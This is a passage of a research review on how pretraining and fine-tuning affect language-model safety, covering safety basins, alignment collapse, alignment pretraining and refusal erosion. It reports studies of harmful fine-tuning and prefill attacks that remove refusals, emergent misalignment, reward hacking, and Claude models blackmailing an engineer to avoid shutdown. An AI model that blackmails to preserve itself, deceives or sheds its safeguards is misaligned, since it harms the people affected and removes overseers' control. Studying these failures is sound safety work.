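The part about pretraining is largely an inference, because all the large models they measured were chat versions. They did pretrain a small model of 127 million weights, and its flat region widened as training went on. That seems to conflict with the overtraining experiments on small models, where noise did more damage after longer pretraining, though some of those runs used far more text per weight.

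Model size clearly affected the width of the plateau. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion weights, had a smooth slope and no real plateau, while the 32-billion-weight model's plateau was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's.

A few random directions might be unrepresentative, so Chen and colleagues sampled many and applied the Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the success rate in a sample to estimate a minimum for the overall rate at a chosen confidence level. For example, if all 51 random directions in a sample leave the score unchanged, we can be 99% confident that more than 90% of all directions would. They report the same bound for refusal in Qwen2.5-7B at noise of 0.01 per weight. However, they describe testing noise only up to 0.003, and their raw refusal scores stay constant only up to 0.001. The result is therefore good evidence that most random directions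 behave alike, but it doesn't reliably show how far the flat region extends.

Ordinary handling can apparently move a model's weights out of the safety basin. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Aligned but Fragile* that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which came first in the VISAGE ranking, complies with more harmful requests after noise is added to its weights or after they are quantised, meaning stored with fewer digits to save memory.

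### Why pass-or-fail scores produce plateaus

Peng and colleagues found that scores in algebra, history and foreign policy changed gradually under noise, and inferred that the basin shape was specific to safety. Chen and colleagues found plateaus for every ability they tested, and attribute the disagreement to scoring. They had graded each written answer as right or wrong. When they instead used the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, the score changed smoothly, with no plateau.

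A toy example shows how this happens. Suppose a model always writes the more probable of two answers, a refusal or a compliant one, and the log-odds of refusal are 2 − 10α. As α goes from 0 to 0.1 to 0.3, the probability of refusal falls from 88% to 73% to 27%. But the model refuses at every α below 0.2 and complies at every α above it. The pass-or-fail score therefore stays flat and then drops suddenly, even though the probability of refusal changes smoothly.

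With many requests, the edge should blur. If their log-odds started anywhere between 1 and 3, the failures would be spread over α from 0.1 to 0.3. A nearly vertical edge therefore means that refusals of quite different requests fail at about the same distance.

Chen and colleagues accept that thresholds contribute to the plateaus but deny that they fully explain them. They gave Qwen2.5-7B one harmful request, perturbed its weights nine times, and had it pick the most probable token at every step. The wording changed between runs, but every answer was still a refusal, which they call semantic stability. The noise was therefore strong enough to change which tokens were most probable, and the plateau was not just the same text repeated. The reply is fair, but it rests on one request to one model, and grading by meaning also applies a threshold, since many different texts count as the same refusal.

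### Cliffs in particular directions

To map the worst-case landscape, Chen and colleagues used gradients to search for the most damaging direction. In every model, all the abilities collapsed at the smallest step they tried in that direction.

Fine-tuning directions fell in between. Refusal held up about as well along the line from Qwen2.5-7B to its developer's long-context version as it did in random directions. The flat region was narrower along the direction of fine-tuning on general instructions. Refusal collapsed quickly along the direction of harmful fine-tuning, while the other abilities remained.

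Their measurements of distance show how little the length of a move reveals.

| Change from the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B | Distance in weight space |
|---|---|
| Brief harmful fine-tuning | 0.071 |
| Fine-tuning on general instructions | 3.14 |
| To its own base model | 26 |
| To the official long-context version | 152 |
| Random noise of 0.003 per weight | 251 |
| To Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,821 |

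Chen and colleagues use 251 as the radius of the basin and conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside it. But the base model, which lacks the chat model's safety training, is also inside it, at about a tenth of the radius.

Random noise hardly moves a model along any one direction. Noise of 0.003 on each of 7 billion weights has a total length of 0.003 × √7,000,000,000, or about 251, but it typically moves the weights only about 0.003 in a given direction. The harmful run moved the weights by 0.071, about 24 times as far in its own direction as the noise typically did. A region can therefore be hundreds of units wide when measured with random noise, even if training can leave it by moving less than one unit.

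The same arithmetic limits a guarantee that Chen and colleagues prove. If a model keeps an average score of p under noise of size σ per weight, then after any further move of length D the noisy model's average score is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, a move of 0.003 leaves a score of at least 61%, while a move of 0.01 guarantees only 2%. The bound has to hold in the worst direction, so it runs out at about the distance that noise covers in a single direction. All the fine-tuning runs in the table went farther.

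Peng and colleagues wrote that safety stays intact as long as fine-tuning stays within the safety basin. Bach and colleagues define the basin as the connected region around the aligned model in which compliance stays below a threshold, which makes the claim true by definition. If the basin is instead the ball around the aligned model within which random noise in the weights leaves safety intact, the claim is a testable prediction, and the position of the base model is evidence against it.

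### The narrow safety basin

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a safety basin by the direction of a weight change as well as its size. They subtracted an unaligned model's weights from those of its aligned version and called the difference the alignment direction. Llama-2-7B kept refusing after large moves along this direction but stopped after small moves in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. They define a narrow safety basin as a region where refusal survives moves of up to ε₁ along the alignment direction and up to ε₂ along the harmful one, with ε₁ much larger than ε₂. Moves along the alignment direction are still limited on one side, because subtracting the whole difference from the aligned weights gives the unaligned model.

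The AsFT training method penalises the part of each update that is perpendicular to the alignment direction. In tests on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with varying amounts of harmful data, ordinary fine-tuning led to unsafe answers 21.5% of the time on average, and AsFT cut this to 4.1% with no loss of accuracy on the new task.

The geometrical argument for the method is weaker than the results. Yang and colleagues treat directions perpendicular to the alignment direction as the harmful ones, because harmful updates had a cosine similarity of only about 0.0006 with it. But their random directions were also nearly perpendicular, with a similarity of about 0.008, and refusal survives random moves best. Almost any update is nearly perpendicular to a given direction, so a penalty on the perpendicular part may fall on most of the update, and some of the benefit may come from moving the weights less.

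Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for weight directions specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models and found none. They identified the main directions in which alignment had changed the weights, then fine-tuned the models further and kept only the part of each update along those directions. This part preserved more of the benefit of mathematics training than an equally large part along random directions, but also more of the damage from harmful training. When they removed the alignment directions from an update that combined mathematics and harmful training, mathematical ability and harmfulness fell together.

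Any change along these directions seems to have a strong effect, for better or worse, so it is hard to regard them as a safe corridor. A single line through the region might be safe, though, even when other combinations of the same directions are not.

### The fourth-power law

Even if fine-tuning starts out perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety, it may not stay that way. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, derive how fast the damage would then grow. (Max Springer, the lead author, is not the Springer of the overtraining experiments.) They measure alignment by the average log-probability that the model gives to approved responses, and alignment loss by how much this falls. The derivation rests on five assumptions:

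1. The aligned model already gives every approved response exactly the intended probability. A small move Δ then costs about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to changes in the weights.
2. Nearly all of this sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions.
3. The fine-tuning gradient at first has almost no component in those directions, at most a small number ε.
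4. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them, with a strength of at least γ.
5. Training follows smooth gradient flow and is still close to its starting point.

Springer and colleagues call the second, third and fourth together the Alignment Instability Condition. They adopt the first for clarity and say a weaker version is enough.

Two weights are enough to see the result. Let the fine-tuning loss be −x − xy and the alignment loss ½y², and start at (0, 0). The first movement is entirely along x and costs no alignment. But gradient flow gives

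dx/dt = 1 + y and dy/dt = x,

so at early times x is about t, y is about t²/2, and the alignment loss is about t⁴/8. Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. If the gradient had pointed partly along y from the beginning, y would have grown in proportion to t and the loss in proportion to t², which is faster at first. The fourth power thus describes damage that is almost invisible early on and then accelerates.

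In the general case, the drift into the sensitive directions, weighted by their sensitivity, is at least γt²/2 − εt, minus a remainder of order t³. Squaring the leading term, γt²/2, gives the t⁴ in the law. This bound applies only early in training, and it gives no information until t exceeds 2ε/γ. The formula for alignment loss also has a remainder, of order |Δ|³. Total movement grows in proportion to t, so this remainder can be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ early in training. The law therefore also requires this remainder to be small.

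Springer and colleagues tested parts of this theory on two small chat models. Sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions, as predicted. When all the weights were trained, the overlap between an update and those directions separated most of the damaging data sets from the harmless ones. The overlap did not separate them under LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The researchers did not check whether alignment loss grows as t⁴ over a training run, so the exponent is still a prediction. The prediction also concerns log-probability, and under pass-or-fail scoring such smooth growth would look like a long plateau followed by sudden failure.

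*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supports the second assumption but complicates the rest. In the baseline model, the strongest directions accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for safety and 27% for science questions. Alignment then lowered the safety curvature about a hundredfold in most layers, so the aligned model was flat. After fine-tuning on a small harmless data set, curvature in part of the last layer rose 11-fold, and compliance with harmful requests went from near zero to as much as 86%.

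An 11-fold change seems too large to be one of the minor corrections that the fourth-power analysis allows for. But it may partly be an effect of refusals becoming less likely. Guo and colleagues computed curvature from gradients on refusals. These gradients are small when a model gives refusals a high probability, and they would grow if that probability fell for any reason.

### What fine-tuning leaves in place

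A model that has stopped refusing may still contain most of what made it refuse. Guo and colleagues decoded the model's internal state after each layer, as if that layer were the last. In the fine-tuned model, words that begin a refusal still gained strength through the later layers, but words that begin a compliant answer gained more. Starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved its compliance without changing the weights.

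In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from the loss landscape. In six models, they compared the loss on each example before and after fine-tuning on harmless instructions. The correlation ranged from 0.77 to 0.995 for harmful content but never exceeded 0.51 for general instructions. They also mapped the curvature of the loss around Llama-3-8B in two directions, and by their measure the map changed by 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general data. They infer that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of weight space without erasing it.

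This is evidence against the idea that a model leaves its safety basin for an entirely different region, but these measures could miss a loss of refusal. If three harmful texts have losses of 8, 9 and 10 before fine-tuning and 5, 6 and 7 after, the correlation is 1, although the model has become far more likely to write all three. In Llama-3-8B, the average loss on harmful content did stay similar, at 8.54 and 8.09 in the two versions. But whether a model refuses can depend on its first few words, which have little effect on the average loss over a whole text.

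### Tolerance without a pull

The researchers tested the perturbed models without training them further, so their results show how well refusal tolerates changes to the weights, but not whether a basin of attraction would pull the weights back during training.

If training resumed, the slope of the training loss would move the weights, and a flat refusal rate doesn't reveal that slope. In the toy model with log-odds of 2 − 10α, refusal is constant for every α below 0.2. Within that range, training on refusals would still lower α, while training on mathematics might raise it or leave it unchanged. Further training from a plateau could therefore move the model back towards its earlier behaviour, away from it, or in neither direction.

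These experiments also start from a model that has already finished its safety training, so they can't show where the same training would have led from another checkpoint. Guessing is risky because the distance between Qwen2.5-7B's chat version and Qwen2.5-Math-7B is about seven times the noise radius, while the checkpoint that the chat version was trained from is well within that radius of the chat version.

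## Do differences in pretraining survive identical post-training?

The most direct way to find out whether the starting checkpoint affects safety is to pretrain several models differently, give them all the same post-training and compare the results. This is expensive because each checkpoint needs its own pretraining run. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this by varying the text about AI in the pretraining data. They tested whether pretraining a model on many accounts of AI systems deceiving people makes it more likely to deceive people itself.

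They set out to change the alignment prior, which here means how well or badly a base model behaves when a prompt tells it that it is an AI assistant.

### Models that read different things about AI

Tice and colleagues trained their four main models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens of web text. Midtraining, a last stage of pretraining with better data and longer documents, added 50 billion tokens. The baseline model's data was ordinary text, including any discussion of AI. For the filtered model, they removed nearly all documents that discuss AI or describe hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. These made up about 9% of the text and were replaced with repeats of other documents.

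The other two models were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1% of the models' training and imitated news articles, research papers, film plots and other kinds of writing. The AI behaves well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

The test has 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The misalignment rate is how often a model picks the bad action, averaged over eight ways of laying out the question. Tice and colleagues based 2,671 of the questions on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and generated thousands of synthetic documents about each of those situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching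 documents, so they test whether any effect spreads to situations the documents didn't cover.

Among the base models, the baseline had a misalignment rate of 45% on the article questions and 40% on the textbook questions. The rates were 31% and 22% for the filtered model, 9% and 6% with positive documents, and 51% and 40% with negative ones. The positive documents therefore changed answers to the textbook questions, which they were not written for, although the textbook covers many of the same dangers. The negative documents raised the rate only on the article questions.

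Every model then received the same post-training, which consisted of SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 260,000 pairs of answers. DPO normally compares a model with a frozen copy of itself, so the loss function in that stage differed between models even though the data and settings were identical.

### How much of the difference was left

Tice and colleagues also trained models on the synthetic documents only late. One pair was trained on about 500 million tokens of them during midtraining, and another pair on the same amount in a short extra stage after midtraining. The models trained on such documents throughout received about eleven times as many tokens of them. The table shows misalignment rates on the article questions before post-training, and after it with three different system prompts.

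| Synthetic documents | Base model | After, no system prompt | After, "AI assistant" prompt | After, "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| None, AI text filtered out | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Positive, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Positive, midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 20.2% | 13.8% |
| Positive, extra stage only | 0.9% | 15.2% | 14.4% | 9.4% |
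| Negative, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Negative, midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 46.8% | 42.3% |
| Negative, extra stage only | 73.5% | 45.7% | 47.5% | 42.6% |

Post-training reduced the differences between the models but did not eliminate them. The "AI assistant" prompt gives the fairest comparison, because the base models were also told that they were an AI. The highest and lowest base models, which were trained on negative and positive documents respectively in the extra stage, started 73 points apart and finished 33 points apart. Post-training left about 80% of the gap between the baseline and the model trained on positive documents throughout. It left 61% of that gap with no system prompt and 68% with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt. With that prompt, the two models finished at 34% and 9%.

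These figures may overstate how well differences in pretraining survive post-training in general. The safety examples in the post-training data came from datasets about misuse, such as dangerous requests and toxic language, but the test measures deception, power-seeking and resistance to control. With the "AI assistant" prompt, post-training lowered the baseline's rate by less than four points. It also raised the rate of every model with positive documents, which Tice and colleagues attribute to the same mismatch. Post-training aimed at the tested behaviour might well have narrowed the original gap more.

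The measure is also limited, because choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task with tools, which models of this size could not have attempted. How much of pretraining's effect survives depends on what is measured, since post-training removed most of it on a personality questionnaire that covers traits such as narcissism and psychopathy.

Each condition also had only one pretraining run, which cost about $35,000. The standard errors of one or two points come from rewording the questions, so they don't measure how much a second run would have differed. A 24-point gap is less likely to be due to chance than a three-point gap, but the experiment doesn't directly estimate either probability.

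Training on the positive documents slightly reduced the models' ability. The average score on seven standard tests was 49% for the baseline, 45% with positive documents throughout training and 47% with documents added late. Most of the drop came from a few tests. For example, accuracy on questions about everyday physics fell from 66% to 55% in the model trained on the documents throughout. Adding documents also changed the order of that model's other training data, which could by itself have changed some scores.

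### The model that overtook the baseline

The model trained on negative documents throughout gave the strangest result. It was six points more misaligned than the baseline before post-training, but fourteen points less misaligned afterwards with the "AI assistant" prompt. After post-training, it was also less misaligned than the filtered model with every prompt. On the textbook questions, its misalignment matched the baseline's before post-training and was about 20 points lower afterwards.

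This result is hard to explain if post-training simply erased differences between checkpoints, since the two models would then have finished close together. It is also hard to explain if post-training simply preserved them, since the model with negative documents would then have stayed worse.

In a system with one variable, such as the double well, one run can never overtake another. The two runs would first have to reach the same value at the same moment, and because they follow the same rule, they would stay identical from then on. If the misalignment rate were all that mattered about a checkpoint, the same would hold for these models, at least on average over the random batches. The reversal therefore suggests that the result of post-training depended on something in the checkpoint that the misalignment rate did not capture.

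Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. Earlier work reported something similar for toxic text. A model with a clear internal representation of deception could learn to avoid it from fewer examples than a model with a vague one.

Two of their own observations complicate this explanation. First, the model's misalignment rate dropped substantially early in midtraining, while the share of negative documents stayed the same. The change therefore began before post-training, and they found no obvious error in the set-up that would explain it. Second, the models trained on negative documents only late remained about ten points worse than the baseline with no system prompt. Either the benefit requires much more training on these documents, or it requires training on them early, or the reversal was a peculiarity of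 a single run.

OpenAI found a partly similar result in its midtraining experiment. It trained one copy of a model the size of its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' positive documents, a second copy on as many tokens of their negative documents, and a third on neither. After reasoning training, the first two scored at least as well as the third on all seven tests of behaviour in conversation. The model trained on negative documents did best on a test of concern for human well-being in difficult situations, while the one trained on positive documents did best at not blackmailing a person who was about to replace it. OpenAI guesses that training on documents about alignment failures, in any form, made those failures more salient to the model. But these documents were added late in training, and negative documents added late did lasting harm in Tice and colleagues' models,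 so the two experiments don't support a single rule about when bad examples help.

### Early or late in pretraining

Adding documents late had the largest effect on base models. In the positive versions, the rate was 9.2% with documents throughout, 6.0% with documents in midtraining and 0.9% with documents in the extra stage. That pattern disappeared after post-training, when the rates with no system prompt were 13.2%, 24.2% and 15.2% respectively. Adding documents in the extra stage therefore kept about 90% of the benefit of including them throughout, and adding them only in midtraining kept about half. Tice and colleagues conclude that developers can add these documents late, without repeating all of pretraining. However, their comparison can't isolate the effect of timing, because the models trained on the documents throughout also saw many more of them.

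*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that learned to predict exactly the same tokens, but in a different order. A language model wrote short first-person reflections on about a tenth of the documents in a 500-billion-token dataset, judging each document by a constitution, a written set of values. One model, with 3 billion weights, was trained on documents with the reflections throughout pretraining. The second was first trained on the same documents without the reflections. Near the end, it was shown the documents again with the reflections added, and learned to predict only the reflections. Both models then received identical post-training.

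Early reflections had a clear advantage on questions about values. On two-option moral dilemmas about AI, which neither the reflections nor the post-training targeted, the early model chose the risky action about 19 percentage points less often than the late model. The late model did no better than one that had never seen a reflection. In a smaller pair of models, with 1.7 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens, the early model's advantage was only about 4 points, so the effect of timing may grow with scale. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the larger models were also trained on more data.

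The late model resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, as well as the early one or slightly better, and both resisted them more often than models without reflections. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent practice strengthens the refusals that post-training teaches. The best time to intervene may therefore depend on whether the developer wants to change the model's values or its refusals.

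Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, focused on refusals. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and gave them all the same instruction training. They introduced safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, and pretrained a fourth model only on safe text. The safety data included harmful documents rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In some versions, they tagged harmful passages.

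With ordinary text generation, starting the safety data at 20% or 60% generally led to the fewest harmful answers, both in the base models and after instruction training. The base model that had read only safe text did worst. The differences were clearest after further fine-tuning on school mathematics, when the model whose safety data began at 20% did best. Sam and colleagues also tried a safer way of generating text, which compares several continuations and discards those most likely to lead to the harmful-content tag. With that method, the model that had seen the tags from the beginning usually did best.

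Starting earlier also meant more safety data, so timing and amount varied together here too. Sam and colleagues reply that the safest model was often not the one with the most safety data, as it would be if more data simply made models safer. This is also evidence against a simple rule that earlier is better. They speculate that a model may need a general grasp of language before safety data can teach it more than shallow cues.

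A test straight after post-training can miss the advantage of early data. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained versions of a 135-million-parameter model with varying amounts of text about music in the mix. They then trained each version on the music text until its loss stopped improving, and fine-tuned it on 200 million tokens about chemistry. The versions predicted music text about equally well before the chemistry stage, but those pretrained on more of it had forgotten less afterwards.

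Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with a fixed budget, in which each piece of music text appeared once, in either pretraining or post-training. Moving more of it into pretraining made the model worse at music right after post-training but better at it after the chemistry stage. They also found that early exposure helped with other combinations of data and in a model with a billion weights. They did not test safety, but the same could happen with refusals. Two training recipes could look equally good at release but produce models that differ once customers fine-tune them.

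### What the post-training data leave undecided

According to the Bayesian argument for low path dependence, the checkpoint determines only what the post-training data leaves undetermined. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, either by choosing the cheapest crew or by following a charter with rules about qualifications and whose turn it is. Midtraining documents described clerks with one motive or the other. The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion weights and was trained on 190 million tokens of these documents.

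After instruction training, the models learned the task from the same 8,192 examples, in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required, so the examples were consistent with either motive. The models still behaved in almost opposite ways on tests where the two motives conflicted. The model trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model trained on text about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

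Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases where the correct answer went against the motive from midtraining. The first model followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%. Smaller models and models with different amounts of midtraining were similarly sensitive. Evidently, a large difference between checkpoints can disappear after very little training if the training data address it.

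In conversation, however, the first model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. Someone who only asked it about its principles would have missed the change in its decisions. This is a reason to be cautious about any test in which a model states what it would do, including Tice and colleagues'.

Developers also hope that a model will apply what it learned in pretraining to situations that post-training doesn't cover. This is the idea behind model spec midtraining, which trains a model on documents about the behaviour its developer wants before training it on examples of that behaviour. According to Baines and colleagues, *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), by Chloe Li and others, was the first to show that such documents can improve behaviour that the later fine-tuning doesn't cover.

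In their own test, they fine-tuned models on examples of five of the charter's seven rules, then measured how often the models obeyed the other two. GLM-4.5-Air obeyed those two rules 53% of the time if it had read about the charter before fine-tuning, and 19% of the time if it had not. For a Gemma model with 27 billion weights, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two rules without giving worked examples. Most conditions had a single run, and the invented world is far simpler than the situations in which safety matters.

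Minder and colleagues found a similar partial carry-over. They removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model trained early on reflections still cited that article at 21% of its usual rate on average, while a model never trained on the reflections did not cite it at all.

They also found that the choice of post-training data can determine whether a difference in pretraining shows up. Their standard post-training answers had the same reflective style and values as the pretraining reflections. When they used the original answers from public data sets instead, the early model lost its advantage on the moral dilemmas. Someone who had tested only those answers might have concluded that post-training had erased the effect of pretraining. With the matching answers, the advantage persisted whether safety examples made up none of the post-training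 data or 60% of it.

Post-training two checkpoints on the same data rules out post-training as the source of any difference between the finished models. But different data, also used for both checkpoints, could have made that difference much larger or smaller.

### Reinforcement learning and larger models

Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, which now makes up much of the post-training of leading models, and Minder and colleagues leave open whether their effects would survive it. OpenAI's experiment is a partial test at larger scale. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked as expected, with the model trained on positive documents best and the one trained on negative documents worst, but the gaps were smaller. In tests where the models acted as agents, for example by writing code or handling logs, average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI left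 out safety training, so the differences can't have been missing from those tests because of training data aimed at the same behaviour. The differences may never have extended to tasks so unlike the documents, even before post-training.

Baines and colleagues directly compared supervised training with reinforcement learning in a Gemma model with 26 billion weights. After supervised training on the ambiguous examples, the model previously trained on text about the charter followed the charter more often than a control model did, by 34%. After reinforcement learning on the same task, without written reasoning, the difference was 8%, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. In versions that reasoned in writing first, the model sometimes quoted phrases from the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway, which shows that it had kept its knowledge of the charter even though that knowledge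 no longer determined its choice.

Anthropic reports a more lasting effect in its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so when the model had tools and a task of its own, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

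Kutasov and colleagues tried to change those expectations by training models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. They report that the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning and that alignment kept improving during it.

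Anthropic's and OpenAI's results could disagree for several reasons. Anthropic's documents described a particular character and its reasons, while OpenAI's showed various fictional AI systems in dangerous situations. The base models, reinforcement learning and tests also differed. The value of fiction is unclear too. Kutasov and colleagues got good results from stories, but when Tice and colleagues rewrote classic novels to include a kind and steadfast AI companion, this affected the model's answers to their questions far less than documents about the tested situations did. Tice and colleagues suggest that novels contain too much plot and scenery, or that a small model can't generalise that far.

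### Further fine-tuning and attacks

A pretraining difference that survives post-training may still disappear with further training. Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on about 730 million more tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and misalignment rates stayed close to their post-training levels. Because this data had little to do with misalignment, the result is evidence that the gap survives unrelated training, but it gives no reason to expect the gap to survive training that targets misalignment.

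After Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 60,000 chemistry examples, scores on the constitution and the moral dilemmas fell in all the models, but those with early reflections remained ahead. Refusals weakened more. On one list of plainly worded harmful requests, the share that got a harmful answer rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and early reflections gave no clear protection. When 3,000 safety examples were mixed into the chemistry data, the share was about 2% in every model. In this experiment, pretraining had a lasting effect on which option a model preferred in a dilemma, but whether the model refused a harmful request depended mainly on its recent training.

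Pretraining played a larger role in refusals in Sam and colleagues' mathematics test, where the timing of the safety data affected how many harmful answers the fine-tuned models gave. This may be because their pretraining data contained actual refusals, whereas Minder and colleagues' contained reflections on values.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, studied why removing harmful text from pretraining offers limited protection. They built an artificial world of drugs and their effects. A model may tell users that a certain drug causes heart failure, because patients need to know about side effects, but it must not answer a request for a drug that causes heart failure. The harmful answer is the same fact in reverse, and a small model that had never seen the reversed form could still produce it. After safety training, the model refused direct requests, but it gave harmful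 answers to 31% of requests when an attacker wrote the first words of its reply, and to 43% after harmless fine-tuning.

Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions dropped from 73% to 54%. Li and colleagues' own method inserts a short label after each passage of pretraining text, marking the passage as safe or unsafe. This reduced the rates to 8% and 2%, with 75% accuracy on harmless questions. In models with 1.7 billion weights pretrained on 100 billion tokens of real text, the labels also made four kinds of attack less successful. However, the models pretrained with labels also had them in their post-training data, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the checkpoint and how much from post-training.

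None of the pretraining mixtures in *Alignment Pretraining* protected against emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. All four became broadly misaligned on each data set, and no mixture did consistently better. The model with positive documents had been by far the best before this fine-tuning, but afterwards it recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

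*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which was trained on about 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. The documents were meant to keep the model from associating reward hacking with a generally bad character, so that learning to reward hack later would not make it more broadly misaligned. They did not prevent the broader misalignment. However, this training came after post-training, so the result doesn't show whether the same documents would have worked during the original pretraining.

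## Can checkpoints that behave alike be led apart by the same training?

The base models in *Alignment Pretraining* already gave different answers before post-training, so anyone who tested them had some warning. If two checkpoints score the same on every test but identical further training makes them diverge, a developer has no such warning and cannot choose between them by test scores alone. The starting points 0.01 and −0.01 in the double well are such a pair.

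### Six branches from one checkpoint

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, saved after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They pretrained each copy on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of its training so far. Only the text in this final window differed:

- ordinary web text
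- web text chosen with a different filter
- normative text, such as published rules for AI models and surveys of people's values
- safety text, which contains harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts
- mathematical web pages
- synthetic educational text

All six branches then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of them refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs of answers. The DPO data rewarded helpfulness and did not target safety.

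A branch can finish with a high refusal rate because it started high or because it lost little. To separate these, Lu and colleagues define refusal erosion, E, as the refusal rate after SFT minus the refusal rate after DPO. The protection of a branch c is then

P(c) = E(web text) − E(c).

If the web-text branch loses 40 points of refusal and another branch loses 30, the second has a protection of 10 points.

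After SFT, the web-text branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text branch 88.2%. Their scores on instruction following and general ability also differed by no more than about a point. DPO then lowered their refusal rates by very different amounts. The table gives the drop in percentage points on three lists of harmful requests, and includes a branch that went straight from the 49-billion-token checkpoint to SFT.

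| List of requests | No final window | Web text | Safety text | Protection from safety text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest (unsafe requests) | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The safety-text branch started about a point behind and finished about seven points ahead, 64% to 57%. Two thirds of the average protection comes from XSTest, which has only 200 unsafe requests. Each figure is the average of three runs that repeated SFT and DPO but not the final window of pretraining.

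Lu and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if one of ten stock phrases appeared near its beginning. This method could have favoured a branch that opens with an apology and then complies. But a trained classifier that judges meaning agreed with the phrase search on 97% to 99% of answers, and the protection measured with it was nearly as large. They also removed test requests that overlapped with the safety text, including about a fifth of the BeaverTails requests.

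### Which text protects refusal, and when

Extra pretraining of any kind may help a little, since the refusal rate fell most in the branch without a final window. The content also mattered. The second kind of web text and the mathematical text gave no protection. Normative text gave no consistent protection, although it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text, so the safety-text branch probably did more than memorise ways of saying no. The results for synthetic educational text are hard to explain by safety content. It gave strong protection on XSTest and little on AdvBench, and after DPO its overall refusal rate was not significantly different from that of the safety-text branch.

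The order of the text mattered too. Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, 500 million tokens of each, in opposite orders. The branch that ended with safety text lost 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points on the three lists, averaging 20.9. The branch that ended with web text lost 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7, averaging 35.9. So 500 million tokens of web text were enough to remove the benefit of the safety text before it, whereas the SFT stage did not remove it. In Minder and colleagues' work, late reflections also protected refusals at least as well as early ones.

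### Reinforcement learning and a second model

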